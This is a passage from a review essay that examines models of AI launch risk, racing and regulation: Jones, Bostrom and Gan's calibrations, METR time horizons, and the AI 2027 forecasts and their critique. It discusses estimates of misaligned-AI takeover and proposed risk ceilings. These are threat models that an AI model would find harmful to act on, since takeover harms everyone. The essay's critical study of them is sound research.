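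Without discounting, benefits that continue forever can add up to infinity. *Is artificial intelligence a hazardous technology?* (Herzog, 2024) uses no discount rate and avoids this problem by stopping the calculation at a fixed date. This is still a severe form of discounting, because everything after that date counts for nothing.

### Future generations

*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs the risk of launching superintelligence against the risk that another catastrophe destroys humanity first. For humanity as a whole, the rule for when to launch looks like Bostrom's, except that the yearly risk of extinction from other causes replaces the individual death rate. Suppose this extinction risk is 0.1% a year, the figure in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's example, and a successful launch ends it. If safety work lowers the launch risk by 10% a year, humanity should wait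 until the launch risk is down to 0.9%, instead of the 18.6% that follows from using the individual death rate. If the launch risk starts at 20%, the wait is 29 years instead of eight months.

This difference comes entirely from whose survival counts. It also explains Binder's worry that selfish decision-makers will accept larger gambles than humanity should, so giving them better safety techniques may not always make extinction less likely. A defender of Bostrom's approach can answer that governments rarely give much weight to people who might live thousands of years from now, and that many people alive today would die during those 29 years.

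Caring about future generations can make Jones's planner more or less cautious. With γ = 2, discounting the future very little lowers the acceptable risk for infinite consumption from 7.1% to 3.1%. If AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because future people would live longer too and the planner now gives them almost full weight.

The 91% figure should be treated with caution because Jones holds the birth rate constant, so lower mortality makes the population grow faster forever. Jones responds with a second example, in which the number of births each year is fixed and lifespans double, and the acceptable risk is still 50%. But if the Earth could support only a fixed number of people, longer lives would mean fewer births, and a planner who adds up everyone's years of life would gain nothing from the longer lives.

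### The value of survival

Jones sets the value of being dead at zero and infers the value of being alive from the money people accept for taking small risks of death. The 7.1% cut-off depends heavily on the inferred value. It would rise to 12.5% if a year of life were worth 3 times annual consumption instead of 6, and fall to 3.8% if it were worth 12 times.

Herzog uses the same kind of evidence to put a price on AI risks short of extinction. The estimated probability of 0.002% to 0.006% over a century corresponds to a global cost of $1.44 trillion to $4.32 trillion, or about $9 million for each expected death in a population of eight billion. Herzog finds no such balance for extinction and considers it reasonable to prohibit the applications that threaten it. This caution seems justified, since the amount people will pay to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of their own death is a poor measure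 of the value of humanity's survival.

Jones and Bostrom both treat a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of people. The risk to any one person is the same in both cases, but extinction would also end everything that people hope to leave behind, and Jones notes that treating it as worse could lead to lower cut-offs. The equivalence also means that, under Bostrom's simplest measure, a launch certain to kill 97% of people and give the rest 1,400 years of life would roughly break even. Average life expectancy is therefore not enough to judge a policy, even for someone who cares only about people alive today.

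### Who bears the risk and who gains

The amount of risk worth taking also differs from person to person, though everyone is subject to the same decision. In Jones's first model with γ = 2, an American with average consumption should accept an extinction risk of up to 1.7% a year in return for 10% growth. Someone with half that consumption should accept up to 4%, and someone with twice as much should accept up to 0.8%.

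Bostrom likewise finds that people who are old, ill or poor have more reason to want an early launch, because they have less to lose and less time to wait. If a government gives extra weight to those who are worst off, the best launch date is earlier. One objection is that a person who reaches about 70 has had a full life, so the young, who can wait longer, should come first. Bostrom answers that old age seems less worth prolonging mainly because of illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. Even now, most elderly people value the time they have left. In a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

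These arguments assume that the people who face the risk also receive the benefits. Jones gives everyone the same growth rate, and Bostrom sets aside the question of which countries and companies would profit most. If the gains went mainly to the owners of AI companies, poor people would face the same risk of extinction for little benefit, and their poverty would no longer be a reason to develop AI quickly.

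## Setting the parameter values

In Jones's model, raising the yearly risk by one percentage point can change the best policy from using AI for decades to banning it, and the risk figures are invented. Anyone using a result like this needs to check how its parameter values were chosen.

Modellers set parameter values in four ways. They can measure a quantity, such as a company's installed computing power. They can fit a value by choosing the one that makes the model reproduce some target. They can ask experts. Or they can assume a value because it seems reasonable or keeps the mathematics simple. Reporting a fitted value to many decimal places doesn't make it more reliable than its target, which may itself be a guess.

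Expert answers can depend heavily on the wording of the question. *AI Futures Model* (2025) cites a 2023 survey in which AI academics gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every possible task, but 2116 for machines that can take over every occupation. A machine that is better at every task could presumably do every job, so the 69-year gap is hard to explain except by the wording.

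### Where Gan's numbers come from

Gan marks the origin of each input to the takeoff model, which makes them easy to sort.

| Source | Inputs |
|---|---|
| Measured | None |
| Judgements by the AI Futures Project | Takeoff period of 18 months at full speed; 75% probability of catastrophe; 40% with safety rules; three companies |
| Assumed by Gan | Computing power that doubles every six months; 50% of it for research and 5% for safety; equal state and step hazard; three quarters of the hazard in the upper half of the capability range; a prize worth half of what the industry stands to gain; a discount rate of 3% a year |
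| Fitted | Research productivity (to the 18 months); size of the hazard (to the 75%); speed of safety learning (to the 40%); value of a head start (to the 50% research share) |

Some of the assumed numbers could in principle be measured. Companies know how fast their computing power grows and how they divide it, though they rarely publish these figures.

The judgements come from a single worked example in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a post of 5 August 2026 that the group put together in about a week. It proposes several ways for the US government to slow AI development:

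- a temporary pause
- minimum shares of computing power for serving customers (for example 70%) and for published safety research (25%)
- a ban on using AI models for AI research until about nine months after their training
- a ceiling on the risk a company may create, as estimated by outside assessors with the access of an employee

To illustrate the ceiling, the group imagines assessors who conclude that a full-speed takeoff would last 1.5 years and carry a 75% chance of irreversible AI takeover. These assessors also conclude that the ceiling could reduce that chance to around 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. With three companies, the average risk in the example is roughly 1% a month. The group offers these figures "for the sake of example" and says it is highly uncertain about how fast takeoff will be and how hard it is to align AI.

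In the example, the 40% seems to describe safer development over roughly the same period, because three companies that each add 1% a month reach a total of 40% after about 17 months. Gan instead applies the 40% to a twelve-month pause at the start, and calls this a modelling assumption. If such a pause lowered the probability only to 60%, the fitted speed of safety learning would be a quarter lower.

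The 75% has a little more support. Gan notes that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research gave the same figure for a takeoff with almost no safety effort. But this is another expert's judgement, and other estimates are much lower. The forecasting group Samotsvety put the risk of a takeover by misaligned AI before 2100 at 25%, which Gan uses as an alternative, and surveys of AI researchers report medians of 5% to 10%. Part of the difference is that Gan's figure applies only if a full-speed takeoff happens. Still, if the risk from such a takeoff is below about 11.8%, no value of a head start makes Gan's companies race at the assumed speed, so someone who puts that risk at 10% can't use this calibration.

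### What a racing speed can't reveal

Gan sets four parameters to match four targets, and the model reproduces all four targets exactly. This match is no evidence that the model is right, because a modeller with as many adjustable parameters as targets can usually match them all. Testing the model requires checking whether it also reproduces something that was not used to set its parameters.

A fit can also leave parameters undetermined. Economists call a parameter identified if the data allow only one value for it. In Gan's race, the assumed racing speed determines only the product of κ (the value of a head start) and π (the prize's share of the industry's stake):

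κπ = (V − Nr)/(N − 1).

With a value of a month V of 8.25%, three companies (N) and a monthly discount rate r of 0.25%, the size of the prize multiplied by its dependence on speed is 3.75% a month. The equation fixes only this product, so the prize could be small and depend heavily on speed, or large and depend on it only slightly.

| Prize compared with one company's business | π | κ | A year's head start multiplies the odds by | If one company slows slightly, its rivals |
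|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 25% | 0.150 | 6.0 | speed up |
| 3 times as large | 50% | 0.075 | 2.5 | don't react |
| 9 times as large | 75% | 0.050 | 1.8 | slow down |

The last column follows from Gan's result that, starting from an even race, rivals respond to one company's restraint by slowing down if the prize is more than N(N − 2) times the value of one company's business. Here that threshold is three times. A regulator could therefore know exactly how fast companies race and still not know whether one company's restraint would make its rivals slow down or speed up. Gan's choice of π = 50% lies exactly on the boundary between these two responses. To separate κ from π, a modeller would need another kind of observation, such as how many customers switch when one company releases a better model a few months before the others.

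Gan attributes to the contest whatever the other forces leave unexplained, so the contest's share of the gap between the racing hurdle and the common rule's hurdle, about 94%, also comes from the calibration. As Gan points out, choosing a different prize share and refitting κ would not change this percentage.

### What people can measure

The most widely used measurement of AI progress is the time horizon, developed by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR gives AI models tasks, mostly in software, and records how long skilled people need for them. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. Its 80% horizon is shorter because the model must succeed more often.

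Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists some of METR's time-horizon results, which rose from about 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the test and METR had too few harder ones to find its limit. If the horizon doubles every four months, that interval spans about 15 months of progress. Lee adds that the tasks are well defined and easy to check, unlike much of the work people do.

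METR published an 11-week investigation of Anthropic on 5 November 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that the company's scores on a combined index of benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR's overall estimate was that progress had roughly doubled in speed, though it could not rule out a speedup of anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that this estimate might be too high because the index covers tasks that are easy to check and the earlier growth may have been unusually slow.

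METR also estimated that about 80% of the acceleration came from Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. This figure is a judgement that outsiders can hardly check, because Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind it from the public version, including most of the evidence that METR found most convincing, as Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI*. In informal polls on Anthropic's chat system, staff said they felt 12 times as productive with the latest internal model. METR treated those polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and speeding up individual employees doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

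These measurements describe capability and speed, but they don't help estimate p_r, the disaster probability on which every zone of the DSAIR model depends. Measuring p_r would require watching many developers ignore safety for a whole race and counting how many lost everything. Records of product failures might give a rough figure for an ordinary product. But the risk of an irreversible disaster has to be assessed in advance because one failure is already too many, as the AI Futures Project says of its own proposed ceiling. It adds that METR's existing risk report contains no numerical risk estimates, even though companies gave METR access to prepare it.

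### A curve that reaches infinity

Forecasts of when AI will reach a given capability have far more data behind them than models of disaster, so they show how much we can settle with data. The best-known example is *AI 2027* by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), a month-by-month story of how AI might surpass humans, published that April with the forecasting models behind it. They considered 2027 the most likely single year, though their median dates were somewhat later. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, one of the forecasters, grants that adding detail makes a story less likely to come true, but still thinks it useful to spell out specific hypotheses.

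One of the models predicted when AI would become a "superhuman coder", able to do the work of a company's best programmers 30 times as fast. It started in 2025 with an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes and extended the trend in that horizon to a threshold that each forecaster chose. Lifland chose ten years of human work, and another chose a month and a half. The model then moved the date earlier to allow for AI speeding up AI research.

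The forecasters gave about 40% probability to exponential growth, in which the horizon doubles every 4.5 months. They gave another 40% or so to superexponential growth, which means any growth faster than exponential. In their version, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The time that all the doublings take together is

4.5 + 4.05 + 3.645 + … = 4.5/0.1 = 45 months.

Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into 45 months. Written as a formula, the horizon after t months is

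H(t) = H₀ · (1 − t/45)^(−6.58),

where H₀ is the starting horizon and the exponent is ln 2 divided by ln 0.9.

| Months after the start | Exponential growth | Superexponential growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 12 | 1.6 hours | 1.9 hours |
| 24 | 10 hours | 38 hours |
| 36 | 64 hours | 9,900 hours |
| 44 | 220 hours | 19 billion hours |
| 45 | 256 hours | infinite |

The starting level hardly affects when the superexponential curve reaches a high threshold. The curve takes 29 months to rise from 15 minutes to 250 hours, or about a month and a half of work. Starting at 15 nanoseconds, which is 60 billion times lower, adds only about 15 months. With exponential growth, the lower start would add more than 13 years.

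### The critique and the replies

In June 2025 a computational physicist who blogs as titotal showed this in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. titotal pointed out that even with a starting horizon of a nanosecond and a threshold of a trillion years, the curve has superhuman coders arriving before the end of 2029. titotal accepted that a curve that eventually breaks down can still be a fair approximation over a short period, but found no evidence for this particular curve.

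The 10% was one of the most influential numbers in the model, yet the forecasters had given no reason for it and had not varied it. They had also entered the starting horizon as exactly 15 minutes, although METR's estimate had visible error bars. So the spread of dates in their published graphs left out two sources of uncertainty.

titotal then went through the arguments for superexponential growth:

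- The forecasters said that companies now release models sooner after training them. titotal replied that this makes recent progress look faster than it was, so correcting for it would flatten the curve.
- They thought the step from week-long to year-long tasks might be about half as hard as the step from an hour to a week. This fits the 10% (six doublings at 0.9 each give 0.53), but titotal doubted it, partly because AI models have far fewer examples of long projects to learn from.
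- They pointed to faster growth in 2024 and 2025. As METR had warned, that could be a one-time gain from training models to act as agents.

Lifland checked the critique for factual errors before it appeared. Lifland disagreed with titotal about method but agreed to drop the argument about release dates, and an updated version of the model replaced the single 10% figure with a range. The AI Futures Project kept superexponential growth in its next model, reasoning that AI will eventually outperform humans at tasks of every length. If that premise is right, the horizon must become infinite at some point, but the premise doesn't show whether this takes four years or forty.

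The data could not settle the choice between the two curves in the table either, because after a year they differ by less than METR's error for a single model. But the choice greatly affects forecasts for later years. Daniel Kokotajlo, who led *AI 2027*, calculated in December 2025 that switching from superexponential to exponential growth would delay full coding automation by about five years, to 2034. An exponential trend with a four-month doubling time gave 2030 instead.

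The group's broader defence of flawed models resembles Epstein's case for explicit ones. The group says that only some of its parameters are based on data and that the others are "intuitive guesses", and it invites readers to change them. titotal's critique supports this defence, since nobody could have found the 45-month limit if the model had not been written down. But nearly a million people visited the *AI 2027* website within weeks, and presumably few of them read the code.

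### Three revisions in a year

The model of December 2025 predicted superhuman coders 3 to 5 years later than the *AI 2027* model. With Lifland's median values and superexponential growth, the date moved from January 2027 to December 2031. The group broke down the five years roughly as follows:

| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before coding is fully automated | 2 years |
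| New estimates, mostly for the time-horizon trend | 1 year |
| Slower growth in computing power and staff | 1 year |
| Experiments require computing power as well as labour | 1 year |

The largest change corrected an assumption in the model's structure that the forecasters hadn't noticed. In the old model, doubling the speed of research doubled the rate of progress forever, as if new ideas never became harder to find. The old model also overestimated how much AI would help researchers in the meantime, and a programming error caused about half of the overestimate. The group said that improving the model changed the group's forecast more than new evidence did.

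New evidence then moved the forecasts earlier. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for an "Automated Coder" moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. This milestone is reached when a company would rather lay off all its programmers than stop using AI to write software. One reason for the change was that measured time horizons were growing faster, so Kokotajlo lowered the estimated doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and Lifland lowered it to 4.5. Kokotajlo was also impressed by Claude Opus 4.6 and, as a matter of judgement, cut the time horizon required for full coding automation from three years to one. At a constant four months per doubling, that cut alone brings the date forward by about six months.

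Kokotajlo and Lifland used the same model and largely the same data, yet their median forecasts were two years apart. One of them attributed most of the disagreement outside the model's explicit parameters to "a pure vibes-level difference", since progress in coding agents made 2027 or 2028 feel right to Kokotajlo but not to Lifland. Fitting a model to data still leaves room for this kind of judgement, but confines it to particular parts of the forecast, where readers can see how much it matters.

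In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) relied less on time horizons than before, because nobody knows which horizon corresponds to full coding automation, or whether any finite one does. They added AI companies' revenue and coding uplift (how many times faster programmers work with AI) as indicators. In the simplest version of the uplift forecast, uplift minus one doubles at a steady pace until uplift reaches the level of an Automated Coder. Kokotajlo's median values were an uplift of 2 at the time, a doubling time of 5 months and a required uplift of 20. Uplift minus one then has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

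| Uplift in August 2026 | Basis | Time until uplift reaches 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | Low end of a METR study, roughly a lower bound for Kokotajlo | 44 months |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's median | 21 months |
| 4 | Survey of Anthropic staff | 13 months |

A survey of employees and a study by outsiders therefore lead to dates more than two and a half years apart, even if we assume the same trend for both. METR thought its figures were too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. The figures from staff surveys are probably too high.

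All three indicators gave similar dates, which the AI Futures Project found somewhat encouraging. It also acknowledged that the forecasters may have unconsciously chosen values that confirmed what they already believed. The agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because the same people supplied the guesses for all three indicators.

The group also scores its own predictions. In April it estimated that events were moving about 65% as fast as in *AI 2027*, and in August 70% to 90%, depending on the measures and how it combined them. The scenario also had China's government merging the country's AI projects, which, as far as the forecasters knew, had not happened. Scoring predictions is a better test than fitting a model to past data, because the forecasters wrote the predictions down before they knew the results. The scores would be more convincing if someone outside the group did the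 scoring.

### When the data outran the model

METR's findings at Anthropic went against the August forecast within three months. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI progress was now 1.7 times as fast as it had been historically. The August model had given a speed-up that large by November less than a 4% chance, even with Kokotajlo's values, the most aggressive of the three forecasters' sets. By this measure, AI's speed-up of research was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

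All the forecasters now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. This is an AI that a company would give up all its human researchers to have. The forecasters put the chance that an AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028 at between 35% and 65%.

The forecasters reached these dates in two ways. Simple extrapolations of recent trends gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. They also ran the existing model many times with different parameter values and kept only the runs that matched the 1.7 figure, which gave a median of February 2027. Also requiring a speed-up of 1.2 in May moved the date later.

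The February 2027 date deserves less weight than the simple extrapolations. Filtering kept only a small fraction of the runs, those whose unusual parameter values happened to produce fast progress in November. If the model missed the acceleration because its structure is wrong, those runs match the data for the wrong reasons, and their later predictions may also be wrong. The forecasters looked for explanations of the miss but reached no firm conclusion. The 1.7 figure also depends on METR's largely unpublished judgement that AI caused 80% of the acceleration. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra speed, METR's range of 1.3 to 3 for the total corresponds to an AI contribution of 1.2 to 2.6.

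These revisions also affect Gan's results, because the forecasts and Gan's inputs come from the same group. In October 2026 the AI Futures Project's published medians for the takeoff period ranged from 9 to 18 months, so Gan's calibration, which uses 18 months, was at the slow end. Full coding automation had not arrived by the November forecast, so if an AI that can do all white-collar work arrives before 2028, the takeoff period will last less than 14 months. Gan's calibration stops working at about 13 months.

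## Comparing a model with how people and firms behave

Fitting a model to chosen targets, as Gan did, does not validate it. Someone also has to show that it matches behaviour its author did not use in building it, closely enough for the decision at hand. (Modellers use "verification" for the separate job of checking that a program does what its equations prescribe.)

Modellers cannot rerun the AI race with a stricter regulator, so they rely on indirect evidence. They can have people play the race as a game for money, have language models play it, study how companies react to events, or check how well similar models have performed in other fields.

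### People playing for money

Fernández Domingos and Han based their July 2026 experiment on the DSAIR model. They paired participants recruited online and asked each to act for a company in a technology race. In each round, both players simultaneously chose safe or unsafe development. As in that model, safe work moved a player forward by 1 step and unsafe work by 1.5, and unsafe work paid more in any single round. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so a race lasted nine rounds on average. The player ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2.

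Only players who won or tied could suffer a setback, which wiped out everything they had earned in the race. The probability of a setback rose in proportion to the player's share of unsafe rounds, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

Before collecting data, the researchers registered two main hypotheses. The first was that people would be safer at 90% than at 60%, and the second was that their taste for risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, would predict how often they were unsafe. The data supported neither hypothesis. The table compares people's choices with the predictions that *Humans Are More Diverse* reports for the evolutionary model at its reference setting.

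| Maximum risk | Participants | Unsafe choices | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64% | 99.2% |
| 60% | 105 | 56% | 98.0% |
| 90% | 136 | 56% | 1.9% |

In the simplest version of the theory, a boundary also falls between 60% and 90% maximum risk, but people behaved the same on both sides of it. Over nine rounds, an always-safe player earns 59 units against another safe player and 5.4 against an always-unsafe one. An always-unsafe player earns 121.6 against a safe player and 68 against another unsafe one, each multiplied by the chance of escaping a setback. Under the DSAIR model's rule, copying favours safe play when its two payoffs add up to more than those of unsafe play, which happens when the maximum risk exceeds 1 − 64.4/189.6, or 66%.

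The researchers added the 10% group after seeing the first results. Its higher rate of unsafe play just passes the usual test of significance (p = 0.049), but they ran this group months later and with a different mix of people: 69% were South African, compared with 23% at the 60% level. In regressions that control for nationality and other characteristics, the difference is no longer significant. (A caption in the paper gives the direction the wrong way round.)

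### What seemed to matter instead

Neither hypothesis was supported, so the researchers looked for other patterns in 2,888 choices by 338 participants. The clearest was that people responded to their opponent's last choice. After a safe round of their own, their odds of being unsafe were 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just been unsafe, which would turn a 50% chance into 65%.

The effect in the paper's title, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development*, is weaker. When both players had just been safe, each step further behind raised the odds of unsafe play by about a third (p = 0.048), but this effect is no longer significant if the regression leaves out each player's first choice (p = 0.113). When the player had just been unsafe and the opponent safe, the estimate changes sign, with players who were ahead taking slightly more risk. Even the coefficient for the response to the rival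 drops from 0.61 to 0.28 (p = 0.057) in the preregistered regression, which gives each pair its own general level of unsafe play.

The rules of the game may also explain why players who are behind take risks. A loser faces no setback, and unsafe work pays 1.4 more per round whatever the rival does, so a player too far behind to catch up has no reason to play safe. At 90%, losing can even pay better than winning. A player who starts safe and then copies an always-unsafe rival stays half a step behind and keeps 16.6 units over nine rounds, while the winner keeps 11.8 on average. Some of the unsafe play at 90% therefore did not reduce the earnings of the people who chose it, which may hide some of their response to risk. In this respect the game differs from real competition, where a company whose reckless work causes a disaster is not spared the consequences because it came second.

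Fernández Domingos and Han suggest that policy should reduce competitive pressure. This may be good advice, but they acknowledge that the experiment did not test it, because every participant faced one rival and the same prize.

### A fit made afterwards

The researchers then fitted their evolutionary model to the results. The best fit has a 5% rate of random experimentation and very weak copying (β = 0.01), compared with strong copying (β = 2) in the reference setting. A player who sees somebody earn 50 units more almost certainly copies them at β = 2. At β = 0.01, the probability is 62%, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

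This is weak support for the model, partly because noise alone produces results close to the data. The model's four strategies (two unconditional, and two that start safe or unsafe and then copy the rival) are symmetrical between safe and unsafe play, so if payoffs had no influence, it would predict 50% unsafe play at every risk level. That prediction differs from the human averages by 14, 6 and 6 percentage points, compared with 35, 42 and 54 for the reference setting. The researchers also chose the strategies after studying how people played, and had only three averages to fit.

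The revised model did yield one real prediction, a clearer difference at low risk. The researchers added the 10% risk group to test it, and unsafe play was indeed more common there. But almost any theory would predict more risk-taking when the risk is lower.

β describes people who copy others' success across many races, but each participant played one race against one rival and saw nobody else's results, so they could not copy in this way. The fitted value is therefore weak evidence of how fast companies learn from each other. A better test would have the same people play dozens of races while seeing everyone's earnings, fit β to half of the groups, and use it to predict the other half.

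The experiment is still a warning for models in which disaster risk drives behaviour. Han and colleagues advise regulators to leave developers alone in the compliance zone, where a high probability of disaster is predicted to make nearly everyone act safely. In the experiment, more than half of the choices were unsafe even at a maximum risk of 90%. A liability rule that only raises a careless developer's expected loss might likewise change behaviour less than expected. The dilemma remains because it depends on payoffs, not on what people do. Two safe players earn more than two unsafe ones whenever the maximum risk is above 13%. The game had a £2 prize, so it is hard to judge how far any of this applies to a company's board.

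### Language models in the roles of developer, user and regulator

In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) had language models play the three-way regulation game of Alalawi and colleagues. In each run, copies of one model, either GPT-4o or Mistral Large, played the developer, the user and the regulator. The table covers the version in which users can base their trust on the regulator's record.

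| Users check the regulator's record | Evolutionary model | GPT-4o | Mistral Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcement costs 0.5 | Trust and compliance | Mostly trust and compliance | Mostly distrust and rule-breaking |
| Enforcement costs 5 | Distrust and rule-breaking | Mostly trust and compliance | Mostly distrust and rule-breaking |

Each language model's answers match the theory in one of the two rows, apparently because they are much the same in both. A regulator who relied on GPT-4o would publish enforcement records, while one who relied on Mistral Large would not. Over ten rounds, GPT-4o's developers and regulators started out cooperating but did so less and less, while Mistral's cooperation dipped and recovered. Giving one of the players a short personality, such as "aggressive" for the developer, usually pushed GPT-4o towards distrust. Buscemi and colleagues hypothesise that the models'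 answers reflect real-world attitudes to regulators in their training data.

Newer models still behave differently from people. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, seven of them played the two-person race from the experiment, and their average rate of unsafe play ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. GPT-5.4-nano's rate of 54% was close to the human 56%, but different factors predicted its choices. The opponent's last move carried 48% of the weight in a statistical prediction of people's choices and only 7% for GPT-5.4-nano. People's play covered all eleven patterns the researchers identified, while Claude Opus 5 used only two. Telling a model to be bold instead of cautious raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, whereas people's measured taste for risk made almost no difference to how they played.

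Dave and colleagues cite a review in which most studies found that language-model agents vary less than people do. Researchers do not always look for such problems. *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025) criticises studies that simulate social media to learn how an algorithm changes behaviour but check only whether the simulated posts resemble real ones.

Such agents are useful in pilot studies, where a researcher can find out which instructions players misread before paying real participants. If companies or regulators hand decisions to AI agents, modellers also need to measure how those agents behave. But copies of one model are a poor substitute for an industry, because they differ from each other less than companies do.

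### Events in the industry

Companies' own behaviour would be the best evidence, but a single event usually fits several models. When Amodei promised outside evaluators the access that employees have, Altman promised the same. This could have happened because developers copy each other, because each company had decided that restraint benefits it if its rival is restrained too, or because the same attack alarmed both executives.

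An event that restrains one company but not its rivals would be more informative. If a court order or an accident delayed one developer for several months, researchers could look at whether its rivals sped up or slowed down. That would help them determine the size of the prize in Gan's model, which they can't do from the racing speed alone. To see the rivals' reaction, they would need the companies' own figures on how they divide their computing power.

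Predictions made in advance also help test a model. Gan has predicted on record that the White House accord will not slow the race. If companies keep their present speed, that will be only slight evidence for the model, because someone without a model would probably have guessed the same. A marked slowdown caused by the accord's audits would be strong evidence against the model.

### The record of *The Limits to Growth*

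World3 is a stock-and-flow model of population, food, industry, pollution and non-renewable resources. It supplied the scenarios for *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 report for the Club of Rome, which warned that continued growth would end in falling food production, industrial output and population during the twenty-first century. *A Comparison of the Limits to Growth with Thirty Years of Reality* (Turner, 2008) corrects the common belief that the report predicted collapse by 2000.

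Turner compared the scenarios with data for 1970 to 2000 and found that the "standard run", which ends in collapse, matched best. It was still the best match after 40 years of data, according to *Recalibration of limits to growth* (2023). Herrington (2021), in *Update to limits to growth*, repeated the comparison with a 2005 version of the model and found that two other scenarios fitted best, one in which pollution causes a collapse and one in which technology keeps the decline moderate. The scenario with the smallest declines fitted worst, but the differences in fit were rarely big.

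Nearly half a century of data therefore could not show whether the model's world was heading for a collapse or a moderate decline. In a summary for the Club of Rome, Herrington explains that for several variables the scenarios separate clearly only after 2020. Until then they all describe growth, as would a simple extrapolation of the trend.

The same difficulty affects any AI model with a turning point, such as the moment when regulation catches up with capability. AI modellers may have to wait only months or years for the curves to separate, whereas World3's modellers had to wait decades, but a regulator who waits that long may be too late to act on the result. AI models are also harder to check against data. Governments collect statistics on World3 variables such as population and food, but nobody publishes a series for safety knowledge or the hazard rate.

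### Pindyck's charge against climate-economy models

Integrated assessment models combine a model of economic growth with a simple climate model. Governments use them to estimate the social cost of carbon, the damage from one more ton of carbon dioxide. Pindyck (2013), in *Climate Change Policy*, calls them "close to useless as tools for policy analysis", for three reasons.

The first is the discount rate, which economists often set at δ + ηg, where δ is impatience, η is how quickly extra consumption loses its value, and g is economic growth. With growth of 2% a year, Nicholas Stern's values (δ = 0, η = 1) give a rate of 2%, and William Nordhaus's (δ = 1.5%, η = 2) give 5.5%. Damage of $1,000 a century from now then counts as $138 today for Stern and less than $5 for Nordhaus. Stern estimated the social cost of carbon at more than $200, and Nordhaus at about $20 or less. Pindyck argues that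 each would have reached the other's conclusion if he had used the other's inputs.

The second is the damage function, which turns warming into lost output. No theory determines its shape, so modellers pick one that gives losses of 1% or 2% at 2°C and slightly more at 3°C or 4°C. Nordhaus supported such figures by citing a report from the UN's climate panel, which had taken them from a survey of models of this kind. The third is that a curve chosen to suit mild warming gives no information about damage at 5°C or more, although a catastrophe at those temperatures might be the main reason to act. Pindyck would instead ask experts for rough, plausible probabilities of catastrophe, as analysts did for nuclear war, and treat emission cuts as insurance.

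Defenders of the models, such as Metcalf and Stock (2017) in *Integrated Assessment Models and the Social Cost of Carbon*, accept much of the uncertainty but argue that regulators still need an estimate of the social cost of carbon. In 2006 the US road safety agency left carbon out of a fuel economy rule because estimates varied too widely. A federal court called this arbitrary in 2008 because the value was "certainly not zero". A government working group later ran three models 150,000 times for each of three discount rates. Lowering the rate from 5% to 3% nearly quadrupled the estimate for 2020, and updated versions of the models raised the central estimate by 65% between 2010 and 2016. Metcalf and Stock therefore want a process that keeps revising the estimate. Resources' *Estimating the Social Cost of Carbon* adds that the damage functions are simple but transparent and draw on detailed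 studies of particular sectors, though Pindyck holds that they have little to do with such studies.

Nordhaus (2017) concedes in *Integrated Assessment Models of Climate Change* that standard statistical tests don't apply to these models. As a partial substitute, he looked at how one of them, DICE, had changed over 25 years. The largest revisions were to economic quantities such as output and damages, while the environmental parts changed much less.

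The court's argument also applies to AI. A regulator who ignores the risk of disaster because nobody can estimate it in effect sets it at zero. But this shows only that some estimate is necessary, and Pindyck's second and third criticisms are more serious for AI than for climate. In Gan's model the catastrophe is the main result, and the hazard at each level of capability is as much an assumption as any damage function. The hazard's overall size comes from an illustrative example by another group of forecasters, which is close to the circularity Pindyck found.

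The criticism of discounting matters less for predicting a race that lasts a few years, and discounting makes up very little of Gan's racing hurdle. The criticism applies fully when a modeller weighs benefits that last for generations.

Climate modellers also have two advantages over AI modellers. First, half of their model is physics, which other scientists test separately, and the revisions to DICE suggest that this is the steadier half. Almost everything in a race model depends on how people and companies behave. Second, a government that sets a carbon tax too low can raise it the following year, but it could not correct a speed limit for AI after an irreversible disaster.

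## Testing conclusions and choosing policy when parameters are uncertain

A regulator who must decide about AI before good evidence exists can still find out which of a model's conclusions depend on its uncertain parameters. Sensitivity analysis does this by varying the model's inputs and tracing changes in its output back to them. In *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False*, Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017) distinguish it from uncertainty analysis, which measures how widely a prediction varies without attributing that variation to particular inputs. Many modellers confuse the two. Of the 280 highly cited papers that Saltelli and colleagues reviewed, 24 contained only an uncertainty analysis.

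### Varying one input at a time

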